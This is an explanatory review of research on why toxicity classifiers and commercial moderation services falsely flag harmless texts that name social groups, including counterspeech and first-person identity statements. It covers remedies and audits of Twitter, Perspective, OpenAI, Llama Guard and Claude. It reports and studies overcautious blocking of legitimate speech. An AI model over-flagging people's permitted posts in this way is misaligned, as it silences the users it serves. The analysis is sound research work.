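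Only results that hold the text constant must be due to differences between annotators, because a post's words can't explain why two people label it differently. The first study by Davani and colleagues and the questionnaires in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* are therefore good evidence that beliefs affect labels. But the effect in the Gab study was small, and it was in the wrong direction to explain why classifiers over-flag posts about groups with low competence scores.

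More statistical controls would not settle the matter. A society that looks down on a group is likely to abuse it more, produce annotators who share the prejudice, and write about the group in ways that word vectors pick up, so all three would rise and fall together. Davani and colleagues checked in their second study that the number of posts about each group did not explain the results, but they did not control for the share of those posts that was hateful. Even that control would be flawed, because the share comes from the annotators' labels. If those labels are biased, controlling for the share also removes part of the bias we want to measure.

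If only one of three annotators considers a post hateful, majority vote labels it harmless, and flagging it counts as a classifier error. Davani and colleagues found that annotators disagreed more than twice as much about Gab posts that named a social group as about other posts. Some of the false positives for these groups are therefore posts whose label is disputed, unlike "I am a gay man".

To separate the explanations, researchers could have annotators with different beliefs label the same few thousand posts, train one classifier on each set of labels, and compare the classifiers' false positive rates on plain sentences that name each social group. Because the posts would be identical, any difference beyond the usual variation between training runs would have to come from the labels. Binns and colleagues used nearly this design in 2017, but they divided annotators by gender instead of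 belief and did not measure errors by identity term.

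## Changes to training data and training methods, and what they cost

Dixon and colleagues reduced identity-term bias by adding harmless text that contains identity terms. Training a classifier on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments can instead increase false positives. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, took 50,000 comments of each of four kinds, toxic or harmless and with or without a mention of a group. Most came from Civil Comments, where about 8% of comments are toxic. With this balanced data, a logistic regression's false positives among comments that mention a group rose from 3% to 10%, while missed toxic comments fell from 8% to 5%.

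The 8% and 5% seem to be shares of all comments that mention a group, because the reported AUC of 0.74 is far too low for a classifier that misses only 8% of toxic comments. If so, in every 1,000 such comments the retrained classifier caught about 30 more toxic ones and wrongly flagged 60 or 70 more harmless ones. Half of its training comments were toxic, so it flagged all kinds of comments more readily. False positives rose by an even larger factor for comments that mention no group, from 1% to 6%. The relative gap between the two kinds of comment therefore narrowed, even though people who mention a group had more harmless comments flagged.

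### Swapping group words

Developers can also edit the training texts. *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* starts from about 18,000 tweets, a third of them labelled sexist. A network trained on such data classified "You are a good woman" as sexist. The researchers added copies of the tweets with male and female words swapped and the labels unchanged.

Suppose "women" appears in 200 sexist and 50 harmless tweets, and "men" in 60 of each. A tweet with "women" then has an 80% chance of being sexist, and a tweet with "men" 50%. After adding a copy of each tweet with the two words swapped, each word appears in 260 sexist and 110 harmless tweets, so both chances are about 70%. The data no longer trains the network to treat the words differently, but it makes "men" a stronger sign of sexism than before. Swapping also turns "women and men" into "men and women" with the same label,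 so it won't stop a detector from reacting to the pair.

The team also tried word vectors from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes, and a network that first learned from 60,000 tweets labelled for abuse in general. These are the results for one type of network, with templates about men and women as the second test:

| Change | AUC, ordinary tweets | AUC, templates | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference |
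|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.254 | 0.301 |
| Debiased word vectors | 0.882 | 0.658 | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| Gender swap | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| Swap and debiased vectors | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| General abuse first | 0.874 | 0.761 | 0.181 | 0.241 |
| All three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.059 | 0.081 |

Combining gender swapping with debiased word vectors cut the equality differences by 89% and 98%. These differences only compare errors about men with errors about women. The template AUC was 0.667, which means the network still ranked a harmless sentence as more abusive than an abusive one in about a third of pairs. It therefore treated the sexes alike without becoming much more accurate about either.

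Debiased vectors on their own increased the false positive difference in all three networks tested. The networks probably learned to link "woman" with sexism from the labelled tweets, and debiasing the vectors doesn't change those labels.

Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, extended swapping to 85 Dutch terms for social groups. They tested a BERT-type model on short templates such as "hug [term]" and "destroy [term]", and measured how much its output varied with the term. The variation fell from 0.36 to 0.011 or less on harmless templates, depending on the swapping method, but rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32 on toxic ones.

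Bauer and colleagues call the second result counterintuitive and suspect that unrealistic swaps, such as "coming out as old", caused it. Their results on real posts suggest a simpler explanation. The retrained models recognised 81% to 84% of acceptable posts, up from 72%, but only about 80% of offensive ones, down from 91%. A model that flags nearly every "destroy" sentence treats all groups alike, but once it flags fewer of them, which ones it misses can depend on the group named.

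### Penalising reliance on group words

Another approach leaves the texts alone and changes what training rewards. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, of which 2,027 were hateful. They measured how much a group word w matters to the model's verdict on a text x:

φ(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x without w)]

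Here s is the model's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate", and "x without w" is the text with w blanked out. A language model rewrites the words around w several times, and the average over these versions measures what w contributes regardless of the words around it.

Training then minimises

L = L′ + α × Σ φ(w)²

where L′ is the ordinary training error, the sum covers the group words in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.1, a word with an importance of 2 adds 0.4 to the error, and a word with an importance of 0.5 adds only 0.025.

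The team compared this penalty with simply deleting 25 group words from every text. It tested the models on other Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles that contain the words, which it assumed to be free of hate speech. The figures for harmless Gab posts below follow from the published precision and recall:

| Model | News articles flagged | Hateful Gab posts missed | Harmless Gab posts flagged |
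|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 22% | 33% | 9% |
| Group words deleted | 10% | 40% | 9% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 17% | 31% | 9% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 10% | 31% | 12% |

Deleting the words halved the false positives on news but missed more hate. The strong penalty did as well on news without missing more hate. But it flagged more harmless Gab posts, so a site like Gab might prefer the weaker penalty. The small drop in missed hate may be chance, since the original model's figure varied by about 7 points between training runs.

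The penalty might not help with "women and men". Because φ averages over versions of the sentence with different neighbouring words, it mostly measures the effect of "women" alone. If a detector reacts to the two words together, the penalty could leave much of that reaction in place.

### Fact or opinion

Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner object in *SS-BERT* (2021) that such methods teach a model to ignore useful words. They found that BERT's false positives included "men and women are segregated in mosques" and a message in which a gay man introduces himself. They noticed that harmless texts about groups tended to state facts, while toxic ones tended to express opinions.

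Their model therefore gets an extra input, a subjectivity score from the program TextBlob that ranges from 0 (factual) to 1 (opinion). BERT uses the score only if the text contains one of Kennedy and colleagues' 25 words, which include "women" but not "men". The sentence about mosques scored 0.

The gain was small. Across four test sets, false positives fell from 1,160 to 1,132, while missed toxic texts rose from 420 to 423. One reason is that only 4% to 21% of the texts in each collection contained a listed word. The scores were also unreliable. For example, a harmless tweet about men who cheat on "gorgeous women" scored 0.9, and the model flagged it.

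Even perfectly accurate scores for factual tone would be a doubtful guide to sexism, because people often state prejudice as fact. A detector that treats factual-sounding sentences as harmless could easily miss "Women drive worse than men".

### The limits of automated debiasing

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) used 86,000 tweets to test several existing general methods for stopping language software from relying on shortcuts. One method trains the main network together with a simpler model that sees only trigger words, such as slurs, swear words and identity terms, so that the main network gains little from learning what those words predict. Other methods keep only a third of the training tweets, for example those that were hardest to classify in a trial run.

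| Training | FPR on tweets with harmless identity terms | Accuracy on all tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.2% | 94.2% |
| With crude partner | 11.2% | 90.4% |
| Random third of tweets | 9.3% | 94.1% |
| Hardest third | 6.3% | 94.5% |
| Easiest third | 5.9% | 94.0% |

The crude partner made the classifier worse on both counts. But training on the hardest third of the data cut false positives by 39% without reducing accuracy, which is better than the paper's pessimistic conclusion suggests. Training on the easiest third gave the lowest false positive rate, even though identity terms were more closely linked to toxicity in that third than in the full data. However, that classifier's F1 score on tweets with identity terms fell from 89.8% to 86.8%, and since it made fewer false positives, it must have missed more abuse.

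Zhou and colleagues conclude that correcting labels works better than debiasing a model trained on bad ones. Their evidence concerns dialect. When they changed the labels of 954 tweets in African American English from toxic to harmless, the false positive rate on tweets in that dialect fell from 16.8% to 12.7%. The best of the other methods reached 13.7%.

"Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection" describes a way to correct the labels of tweets in African American English that were marked toxic. The researchers had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, rephrase each tweet in the English typical of white Americans. If a classifier no longer classified the tweet as toxic, they changed the original's label to non-toxic. The paper points out that this can't be done for identity terms, because replacing the group changes what the sentence claims.

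### Why counterfactually augmented data raises false positives

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) pairs each harmful example with an edited version that changes only what makes it harmful. Whether this helps depends on which words the editor changes. Replacing "women" with "people" raises the weight the model gives to "women", as it did in Samory and colleagues' sexism detector. If "I hate Muslims" becomes "I adore Muslims", both versions name the group, so the model has to learn from the verb.

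Sen and colleagues trained detectors with and without such edits and tested them on real posts with gender or identity terms, and on HateCheck. The BERT detectors had these error rates:

| Detector and test | FPR, original data | FPR, with CAD | FNR, original data | FNR, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, real posts | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
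| Hate speech, real posts | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Logistic regressions on the same data had higher false positive rates with counterfactually augmented data (CAD) in all four tests. Across both types of model, CAD lowered the false negative rate in all eight comparisons and raised the false positive rate in seven.

On the 2,224 real posts in the sexism test, the BERT detector with CAD caught about 365 more sexist posts and wrongly flagged about 220 more harmless ones. But more than half of the test posts were sexist, and the trade-off is worse where sexist posts are rarer. If only 5% of a site's posts with gender words were sexist, then at the same rates the detector would catch about 16 more sexist posts per 1,000 and wrongly flag about 200 more harmless ones.

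CAD made the sexism detector flag more posts, but it also made the detector somewhat better at telling sexist posts from harmless ones. On real posts, the sum of its two error rates fell from 0.80 to 0.70. On HateCheck, the sum went from 0.89 to 0.90, so CAD lowered one error rate but raised the other by about as much.

The hate speech detector on HateCheck is the exception. When Sen and colleagues read the sentences that only the detector trained on counterfactually augmented data (CAD) classified correctly, they found positive statements about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". The detector had seen similar sentences in training, because more than half of the edits to hate speech changed words for feelings.

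The hate speech edits also produced both hateful texts (5,096) and harmless ones (5,852), while the sexism edits produced only harmless ones, mostly by removing the gender word. But the edits weren't enough on their own. The logistic regression's false positive rate on HateCheck rose from 0.45 to 0.50 with the same hate speech data, perhaps because adding up word weights represents phrases like "No [group] deserves to die" poorly.

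To separate the effects, Sen and colleagues trained more BERT models on data in which a fifth of the examples were edited. For some models the edits changed only group words, for some they changed only other parts of the text, and for the rest they were an equal mixture of the two kinds. On HateCheck, the models with only group-word edits had the highest false positive rate for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, the mixture lowered the false positive rate without lowering the F1 score. On real posts, the ranking of the three kinds of model was less clear.

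The mixture probably works because the model learns from changes to the group word that hate speech has to be about a group, and from changes to the other words that it has to express hostility.

### Calibration and sending uncertain comments to people

A site can also accept that its classifier makes mistakes and have people check its low-confidence predictions. This works only if the classifier's confidence reliably indicates whether a prediction is correct, and retraining to reduce bias can make it less reliable.

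Surana compared three ways to train a small version of BERT on 160,000 Civil Comments. Ordinary training minimises the average error. Reweighting gives more weight to errors on rare combinations of group and label, such as toxic comments about Jewish people. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) shifts weight during training to whichever combination currently has the largest error.

Both alternatives raised BPSN AUC but lowered BNSP AUC wherever there was enough data to measure it. For comments about women, reweighting raised BPSN AUC from 0.88 to 0.94 and lowered BNSP AUC from 0.95 to 0.85, so the classifier more often ranked attacks on women below harmless comments on other subjects.

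A classifier is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the comments with a score near 0.8 are toxic. To measure this, Surana sorted the predictions into 15 bins by confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a bin's confidence and its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ / n) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where nᵦ is the number of comments in bin b and n is the total. An ECE of 0 is perfect.

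| Comments that mention | Number | ECE, ordinary | ECE, reweighted | ECE, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no group | 18,217 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| women | 566 | 0.039 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| men | 506 | 0.043 | 0.110 | 0.128 |
| Christians | 474 | 0.042 | 0.074 | 0.110 |
| white people | 276 | 0.087 | 0.257 | 0.135 |
| Muslims | 247 | 0.071 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
| black people | 146 | 0.095 | 0.255 | 0.145 |
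| gay or lesbian people | 129 | 0.096 | 0.178 | 0.114 |
| Jewish people | 83 | 0.144 | 0.185 | 0.129 |

Surana concludes that ordinary training hides poor calibration on every group. Small samples probably account for part of the measured error. When 83 comments are split into 15 bins, chance alone produces sizeable gaps between predicted and observed rates, and under ordinary training the expected calibration error (ECE) rises almost steadily as the groups get smaller. But sample size can't explain why reweighting made calibration worse. After reweighting, the ECE is 0.257 for white people and 0.117 for Muslims, although the two groups have similar numbers of comments. Group DRO made the groups equal mainly by making the scores unreliable for all of them.

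Abstention means that the classifier leaves its least confident cases to people. The table shows what happened with ordinary training. The figures for groups are the percentage points by which the error rate exceeded that of comments that mention no group:

| Share left to people | Error rate on the rest | White people | Muslims | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.35% | +19.9 | +9.3 | +3.6 | +5.1 |
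| 10% | 2.41% | +13.1 | +2.2 | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| 20% | 1.26% | +13.5 | +0.8 | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| 30% | 0.75% | +11.4 | +3.7 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

For comments about women or men, the extra errors nearly vanished. The price is that moderators have to read 3,000 of every 10,000 comments.

Abstention, which leaves uncertain comments to people, fails when a classifier is confident and wrong, as it often was on comments about white people. Retraining can cause this failure. Annotators considered the comment "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" harmless. Ordinary training gave it a toxicity score of 0.68, uncertain enough that a person might review it. Reweighting raised the score to 0.99, so the classifier would flag the comment without review. With Group DRO, confidence was so weakly related to accuracy that leaving uncertain comments to people raised the error rate on the rest.

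Surana also tried a separate threshold for each group. This reduced the extra errors for white people only slightly, from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and increased them for women from 3.6 to 4.7. A separate threshold can help when all of a group's scores are slightly too high, but not when a few harmless comments have very high scores.

### Finding the cues automatically

Most of these remedies need a list of groups or group words. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read training examples and write short programs that each check for one pattern. They kept the patterns linked to a label, then edited them out of real texts to see whether the classifier's score fell. They then retrained only the classifier's last layer, on examples balanced by these patterns.

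Tests of the method on Civil Comments measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight groups. The lowest of these 16 figures rose from 59% to 72% for BERT, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The method found patterns for six of the eight groups without those groups being specified in advance. It missed "male" and "female", so someone who wants to fix errors about women and men still has to know in advance which terms to check.

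The patterns also worked differently with another training method, which resembled Zhou and colleagues' use of a crude partner model. For all eight groups, they made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones than a list of insults found by counting words did.

### Can both errors fall?

Group words help classifiers find attacks on groups. "I can't stand women" is hateful because of its last word, and a classifier that ignores this word can't tell the sentence from "I can't stand traffic". Attacks like this are already easy to miss. Wang and Song found that Hy4, a language model, missed hateful HateCheck sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups.

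But ignoring a group word is different from giving it no weight *on its own*. Three invented classifiers, each with a threshold of 0.5, show why:

| Sentence | Group word raises every score | Group word ignored | Group word counts only with hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| I adore women | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| I can't stand traffic | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| I can't stand women | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.82 |

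A classifier that ignores the group's name avoids the false positive but misses the attack. Only a classifier that responds to the name in combination with the words around it gets all three sentences right. Kennedy and colleagues designed their penalty not to apply to such combinations.

The published results show how rarely a remedy has reduced both errors. The tests differ too much for the sizes to be comparable, but the signs are informative:

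| Change | False positives, points | Missed abuse, points |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments | +7 | −3 |
| Group words deleted | −12 (news) | +7 (Gab) |
| Strong penalty on group words | −12 (news), +3 (Gab) | −3 (Gab) |
| Dutch group words swapped | −9 to −12 | +10 or +11 |
| CAD, sexism, real posts | +21 | −31 |
| CAD, hate speech, real posts | +7 | −20 |
| CAD, hate speech, HateCheck | −16 | −22 |

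Only CAD for hate speech on HateCheck clearly lowered both. There, the model could use word combinations, and its training data named the same groups in hateful and harmless sentences that said different things. These two conditions seem necessary, since the logistic regression failed with the same data and BERT failed with the sexism edits. The labels also have to be correct.

Developers can test whether a remedy helps by setting the thresholds so that the old and new classifiers miss the same share of abuse, then comparing how many harmless texts that name a group each one flags. If the new classifier doesn't flag fewer, moving the old one's threshold would have worked just as well.

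Developers also have to decide which error they most want to reduce. Badhe and Tiwari (2026, *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*) gave a language model a written policy and rules learned from its errors, and had it check for exceptions before violations. On one collection, the share of non-hateful posts about certain groups that the model labeled hate speech fell from 40.9% to 16.8%, and its F1 score for hate speech rose from 72% to 77%. False positives for posts about women fell from four of 29 to none. On a second collection, false positives for posts about women rose from two of 27 to five. Most of the original errors in that collection were missed abuse, so the rules learned from them were mainly for catching more abuse.

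## Audits of moderation systems in use

Most of the classifiers in the previous experiments were made only for those experiments, so their false positives harmed nobody, but Twitter's "marginal abuse" model helped decide which tweets strangers would see. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022), Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues studied the model's errors while working at Twitter, with access to the company's labelled tweets.

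### Twitter's marginal abuse model

Twitter used the term "marginal abuse" for unpleasant tweets that didn't break its rules. It left them up but tried not to spread them. The model gave every English tweet a score from 0 to 1, and Twitter did not recommend tweets above a threshold to people who didn't follow the author. Twitter also used the score in ranking replies and in deciding when to ask users to reconsider a tweet before posting it. A wrongly flagged tweet therefore reached fewer people, and its author probably never noticed because the tweet stayed up.

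Five annotators labelled each training tweet, and the majority decided. Twitter picked the tweets in two ways:

| Sample | Tweets | Abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Random, weighted by views | 386,590 | 2.1% |
| High score from the current model, or likely to be reported | 128,068 | 30.5% |

The targeted sample supplied 83% of the abusive examples, but compared with Twitter as a whole, it contained too many abusive tweets with certain words and too few harmless tweets with those words. Dixon and colleagues found the same imbalance for "gay" on Wikipedia, but here the sampling helped create it. The model's scores were also used to choose the next tweets to label, so the imbalance could persist from one version to the next.

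Instead of writing a list of identity terms by hand, Yee and colleagues derived one from the model's mistakes. They took the tweets that annotators had labelled between April and August 2021 and trained a second, linear model to predict, from a tweet's words alone, whether the tweet was a false positive. This second model learned a weight for each of 6,313 words. The team read the 350 heaviest and sorted many of them by theme:

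| Theme | Examples |
|---|---|
| Identity terms already on Jigsaw's list | gay, black, white, jewish, female, male, deaf |
| Identity terms missing from that list | man, woman, girl, gender, religion, islam |
| Words that the groups they insult have reclaimed | slut, bitch |
| Words for objecting to prejudice | racist, privileged |
| Countries and regions | palestine, ethiopia, china |
| Politics | republican, liberal, feminist, trump, biden |

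There were also many words for sex and swearing. The political words suggest that the problem extends to anything people argue about.

"Man" and "woman" were both on the list, and the team counted plurals together with singulars. But the linear model weighed each word separately, so it doesn't show whether tweets with both words fared worse than tweets with one. Some of the weight of "man" may come from its use as an exclamation.

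For the remedy, the team left out politics and sex. For each remaining word, it added random tweets containing the word, half as many as the harmless ones already in the training data. This came to about 46,000 tweets. The team then compared the two versions on tweets from February to May 2022. BPSN AUC, which falls when harmless tweets with the word outrank abusive tweets without it, was the main measure:

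| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst word, BPSN AUC | 0.317 | 0.264 |
| Gap between best and worst word, BNSP AUC | 0.110 | 0.098 |
| AUC, random sample of tweets | 0.963 | 0.961 |

The gaps shrank a little, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. But the BPSN AUC rose for some words and fell for others, and the team could not find out why. Yee and colleagues prefer the new version but call the improvements minimal.

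Judging by the published counts, the effect may have been small partly because Twitter added random tweets, about 18% of which were abusive. Dixon and colleagues had added only harmless text. Suppose the training data had 100 harmless and 33 abusive tweets containing some word, so that about 25% were abusive. Adding 50 more tweets with that word, 9 of them abusive, would lower the share only to 23%.

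### Five screening services and nine groups

Many companies send text to a commercial moderation service instead of building their own classifier. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) tested five such services: Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard (a version of Meta's language model Llama trained for moderation) and Anthropic's Claude with instructions for moderating.

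Their measure of *speech suppression* for a group is a ratio:

speech suppression = FPR for texts about the group / FPR for all texts

A ratio of 1 means that the service flags harmless texts about the group as often as harmless texts in general. Claude flagged about 8% of all harmless texts in one part of the test but 25% of those about men, a ratio of about 3. Perspective and Google return scores instead of flags, so their ratio is the median score of harmless texts about the group divided by the median for all harmless texts. OpenAI returns both flags and scores.

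The test had 543,859 short posts, mostly from older collections of online comments, and 23,722 longer texts of the kind that people might ask a chatbot to write. The longer texts consisted of OpenAI's own moderation test set and summaries of films and television episodes. Instead of paying annotators to label the summaries, the team used age ratings, and counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode was rated suitable for 13-year-olds.

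These are the groups with the highest ratio for each service:

| Service | Short posts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective (scores) | LGBT people, 1.58 | men, 1.22 |
| Google (scores) | non-Christians, 1.20 | non-Christians, 3.58 |
| OpenAI (scores) | non-Christians, 3.26 | women, 1.88 |
| OpenAI (flags) | non-Christians, 2.19 | men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard (flags) | white people, 2.33 | non-Christians, 2.35 |
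| Claude (flags) | white people, 1.97 | men, 2.96 |

Perspective, the service people had complained about in 2017, did well here. Proebsting and colleagues take this as a sign that Jigsaw's work on the problem was effective.

The high ratios for men may come from the choice of texts. About half of the longer texts about men came from OpenAI's test set, compared with 13% of those about women, which were mostly film plots. Harmless texts in a collection built to test moderation are probably harder to classify than film plots, whoever they are about.

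In the audit, Claude's overall false positive rate on short posts is 0.6, and the ratio for posts about white people is 1.97. These figures can't both be right as printed, because multiplying them would mean that Claude flagged 118% of the harmless posts about white people.

The team also fitted regressions that take account of several groups at once, along with a text's length, slurs and whether it was one of the longer texts. For the three services that return flags, the coefficients can be converted into factors by which a group multiplies the odds of a false flag:

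| Texts about | Claude | Llama Guard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| non-Christians | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| women | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| white people | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| men | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| non-white people | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| LGBT people | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| disabled people | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Christians | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| straight people | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Texts about women had higher odds of a false flag than texts about men on all three services. The regression assumes that the two effects multiply when a text is about both, which would make the odds of a false flag from OpenAI's service about 3.2 times as high as for a text about neither. The team released its data, so anyone could test this assumption by adding a term for texts that mention both.

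Some of these "false" flags look correct. The team read 50 false positives from the short posts for each service and classified 23 of OpenAI's and 18 of Llama Guard's as containing biased speech against a named group. These posts counted as harmless only because earlier annotators had not labelled them toxic. Such mislabelled posts inflate the ratio for the group under attack. If annotators missed hostility towards Muslims, for example, a service that flagged it would seem to suppress speech about non-Christians.

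### Why the reasons for the flags differed

OpenAI, Llama Guard and Google also report which category a text falls into. Across these services, texts about disability were more likely than other texts to be flagged for self-harm, texts about non-Christian religions for hate, and texts about sexual orientation, whether straight or gay, for sexual content.

The explanation for "gay" on Wikipedia probably applies to each category separately. If texts about self-harm mention illness and disability more often than other texts, words for disability become a sign of self-harm. The names of religious minorities could become a sign of hate in the same way. Proebsting and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models link Muslims with violence, but they did not examine the services' training data. The plots may also differ. For example, a film about a disabled character may include a suicide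 attempt.

The audit also included the template test by Dixon and colleagues, which keeps the surrounding words the same for every group. Non-Christian terms had ratios below 1 on every service except Google, where they did no worse than Christian terms. The high ratios for non-Christians on real texts therefore seem to come mostly from the surrounding words. LGBT terms are often enough to trigger a flag by themselves. Their ratio was 3.6 for Perspective and 3.59 for OpenAI's flags, even though OpenAI had trained its classifier on similar templates. Since every template names some group, these ratios only compare groups with each other.

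Google's results need a different explanation because some of its categories, such as health and "Religion & Belief", are topics rather than offences. The audit uses a text's highest score in any category, so a harmless summary of a film about Islam can count as suppressed because Google correctly classified it as being about religion. A site could ignore that category, so the ratio of 3.58 probably exaggerates what Google's customers would block.

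### Replies that quote hate

Twitter's list of over-flagged words includes "racist" and "privileged", which suggests that the model also penalised people who objected to prejudice. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* tests this directly with pairs of texts, each made up of a hateful text and an expert's reply. In one pair, the hateful text claims that Jews are born greedy, and the reply repeats the claim and traces it to medieval stereotypes. The reply only *mentions* the words that the hateful text *uses*.

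| System | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, attack on identity | 21% | 33% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

The OpenAI language models made fewer errors of both kinds than Perspective. But how often they flagged replies depended on whom the original hate had targeted:

| Target of the hate | Replies flagged, GPT-3.5 | Replies flagged, GPT-4 | Hate missed, GPT-3.5 |
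|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 14% | 12% | 2% |
| People of colour | 9% | 9% | 27% |
| Muslims | 7% | 5% | 14% |
| LGBT+ people | 7% | 2% | 20% |
| Disabled people | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| Women | 2% | 1% | 14% |
| Migrants | 0.4% | 0.8% | 46% |

GPT-3.5 almost never flagged replies that defended migrants, but it missed nearly half of the hate against them. For Jewish people it did the opposite, flagging more of the replies that defended them and missing less of the hate. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from how readily the model flags any reply about each group. The figures for people of colour mean little, because the percentages are consistent with a sample of 11 replies and one error.

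The researchers then defined the difference between use and mention in GPT-4's instructions, adding that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful. They also gave worked examples and had the model reason step by step before answering. The share of replies it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hate it caught fell only from 80% to 77.6%. Either the instruction or the examples alone reduced false positives to about 5%. The percentages are consistent with a drop from 23 errors to 4, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain, but the direction is clear.

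It is less clear whether the model failed because it confused the two. GPT-4 flagged 12.5% of the replies that it had misread as using hateful language and 6.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For replies to misinformation, where the sample was much larger, the rates were 16% and 4%. The extra examples and reasoning may also have helped in more general ways.

### Toxicity scores in the building of language models

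People who write web pages never find out when a developer's filter drops their pages from a language model's training data, so they can't complain as they could if a site wrongly deleted their comments.

Suppose a collection has a million harmless pages, 10,000 of which mention gay people, and a toxicity filter removes 30% of those 10,000 and 5% of the rest. This leaves 7,000 pages that mention gay people and 940,500 that don't, so the share that mentions gay people falls from 1% to 0.74%. The filter would probably remove short first-person statements most often, since Perspective gave such sentences especially high scores.

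Now add 1,000 pages that are hostile to gay people without using any insult, and suppose the filter keeps 900 of them, because such hate is hard to detect. Their share of all the pages about gay people rises from 9% before filtering to 11% afterwards. A filter meant to reduce prejudice can therefore leave the model with a slightly more hostile selection, although this example leaves out the openly abusive pages that the filter also removes. The model is also trained on fewer harmless texts about gay people, the shortage that caused the false positives in 2017, so the same problem could recur if someone later uses the model as a moderator. The numbers are invented, and neither Twitter's study nor the audit of the five services measured how large the effect is in real training data.

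Developers can also use toxicity scores to judge what a finished chatbot writes. In 2019, Perspective scored "I am a deaf person" far higher than "I am a tall person". A developer who used those scores to pick the least toxic version of a chatbot, on average, would tend to favour one that avoided the subject of deafness. Training a chatbot to lower its score would encourage the same avoidance.

A third use is to check each reply before the user sees it, as OpenAI does with its moderation endpoint. Small error rates add up over a long conversation. In the audit, OpenAI's endpoint flagged about 3% of the harmless longer texts and about 15% of those about men. If a chatbot wrote ten passages at these rates and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 26% in general and 80% for a story about men. The true chances are probably lower, because passages from the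 same story resemble each other and so their errors are not independent. A human moderator can't review the flags first, because the check has to finish while the user waits.

### Campaigners and platforms in 2026

In June 2026 the American LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD published *Build for Everyone*, a report on AI. The report accepts that sites need automated moderation to cope with the volume of posts. It says current systems both miss harassment and suppress legitimate LGBTQ posts, and it asks for human oversight and regular updates. It also warns that many sites build on the same few language models, so one model's errors can spread to all of them.

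GLAAD's report mostly collects other people's findings, as its Jenni Olson acknowledged in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *GLAAD Maps Where AI Fails LGBTQ People and How to Fix It*. It cites a survey in which 71% of LGBTQ adults in the United States worried about AI bias in moderation, while 65% hoped that AI would improve moderation and protect LGBTQ users. The survey did not measure how often moderation systems make errors. *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (Axios, 2026) adds that the same problems affect other minorities and politically disfavoured groups. The audit of the five services supports a broad view of who is affected, since it also found extra false flags on texts about men and white people.

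In July, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, published *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace* (York and McSherry, 2026). York and McSherry treat automation as permanent and argue that software should help human moderators, not replace them. They also argue that companies should disclose when they use automation and audit it for bias, and that people should decide appeals.

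EFF also cites a leaked figure from Meta, whose software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, rather than that Meta deleted 77% of all harmless Arabic posts, so we can't compare it with the false positive rates above. The figure also concerns a language and a type of content, not identity terms.

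Platforms defend automated moderation mainly by pointing to the volume of posts. Yee and colleagues also call automation crucial because of this volume, and add that marginalised groups need it most because they receive the most harassment. EFF concedes that software can spare moderators from reading horrific material and might become more accurate. For chatbots, Proebsting and colleagues accept the risk of real harm from what they write as a legitimate reason for companies to err on the side of caution.

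Only some of these claims rest on measurement:

| Claim | Who makes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation suppresses legitimate LGBTQ posts | GLAAD, EFF | Mostly research by others and individual cases |
| Meta wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time" | EFF | Leaked company figure |
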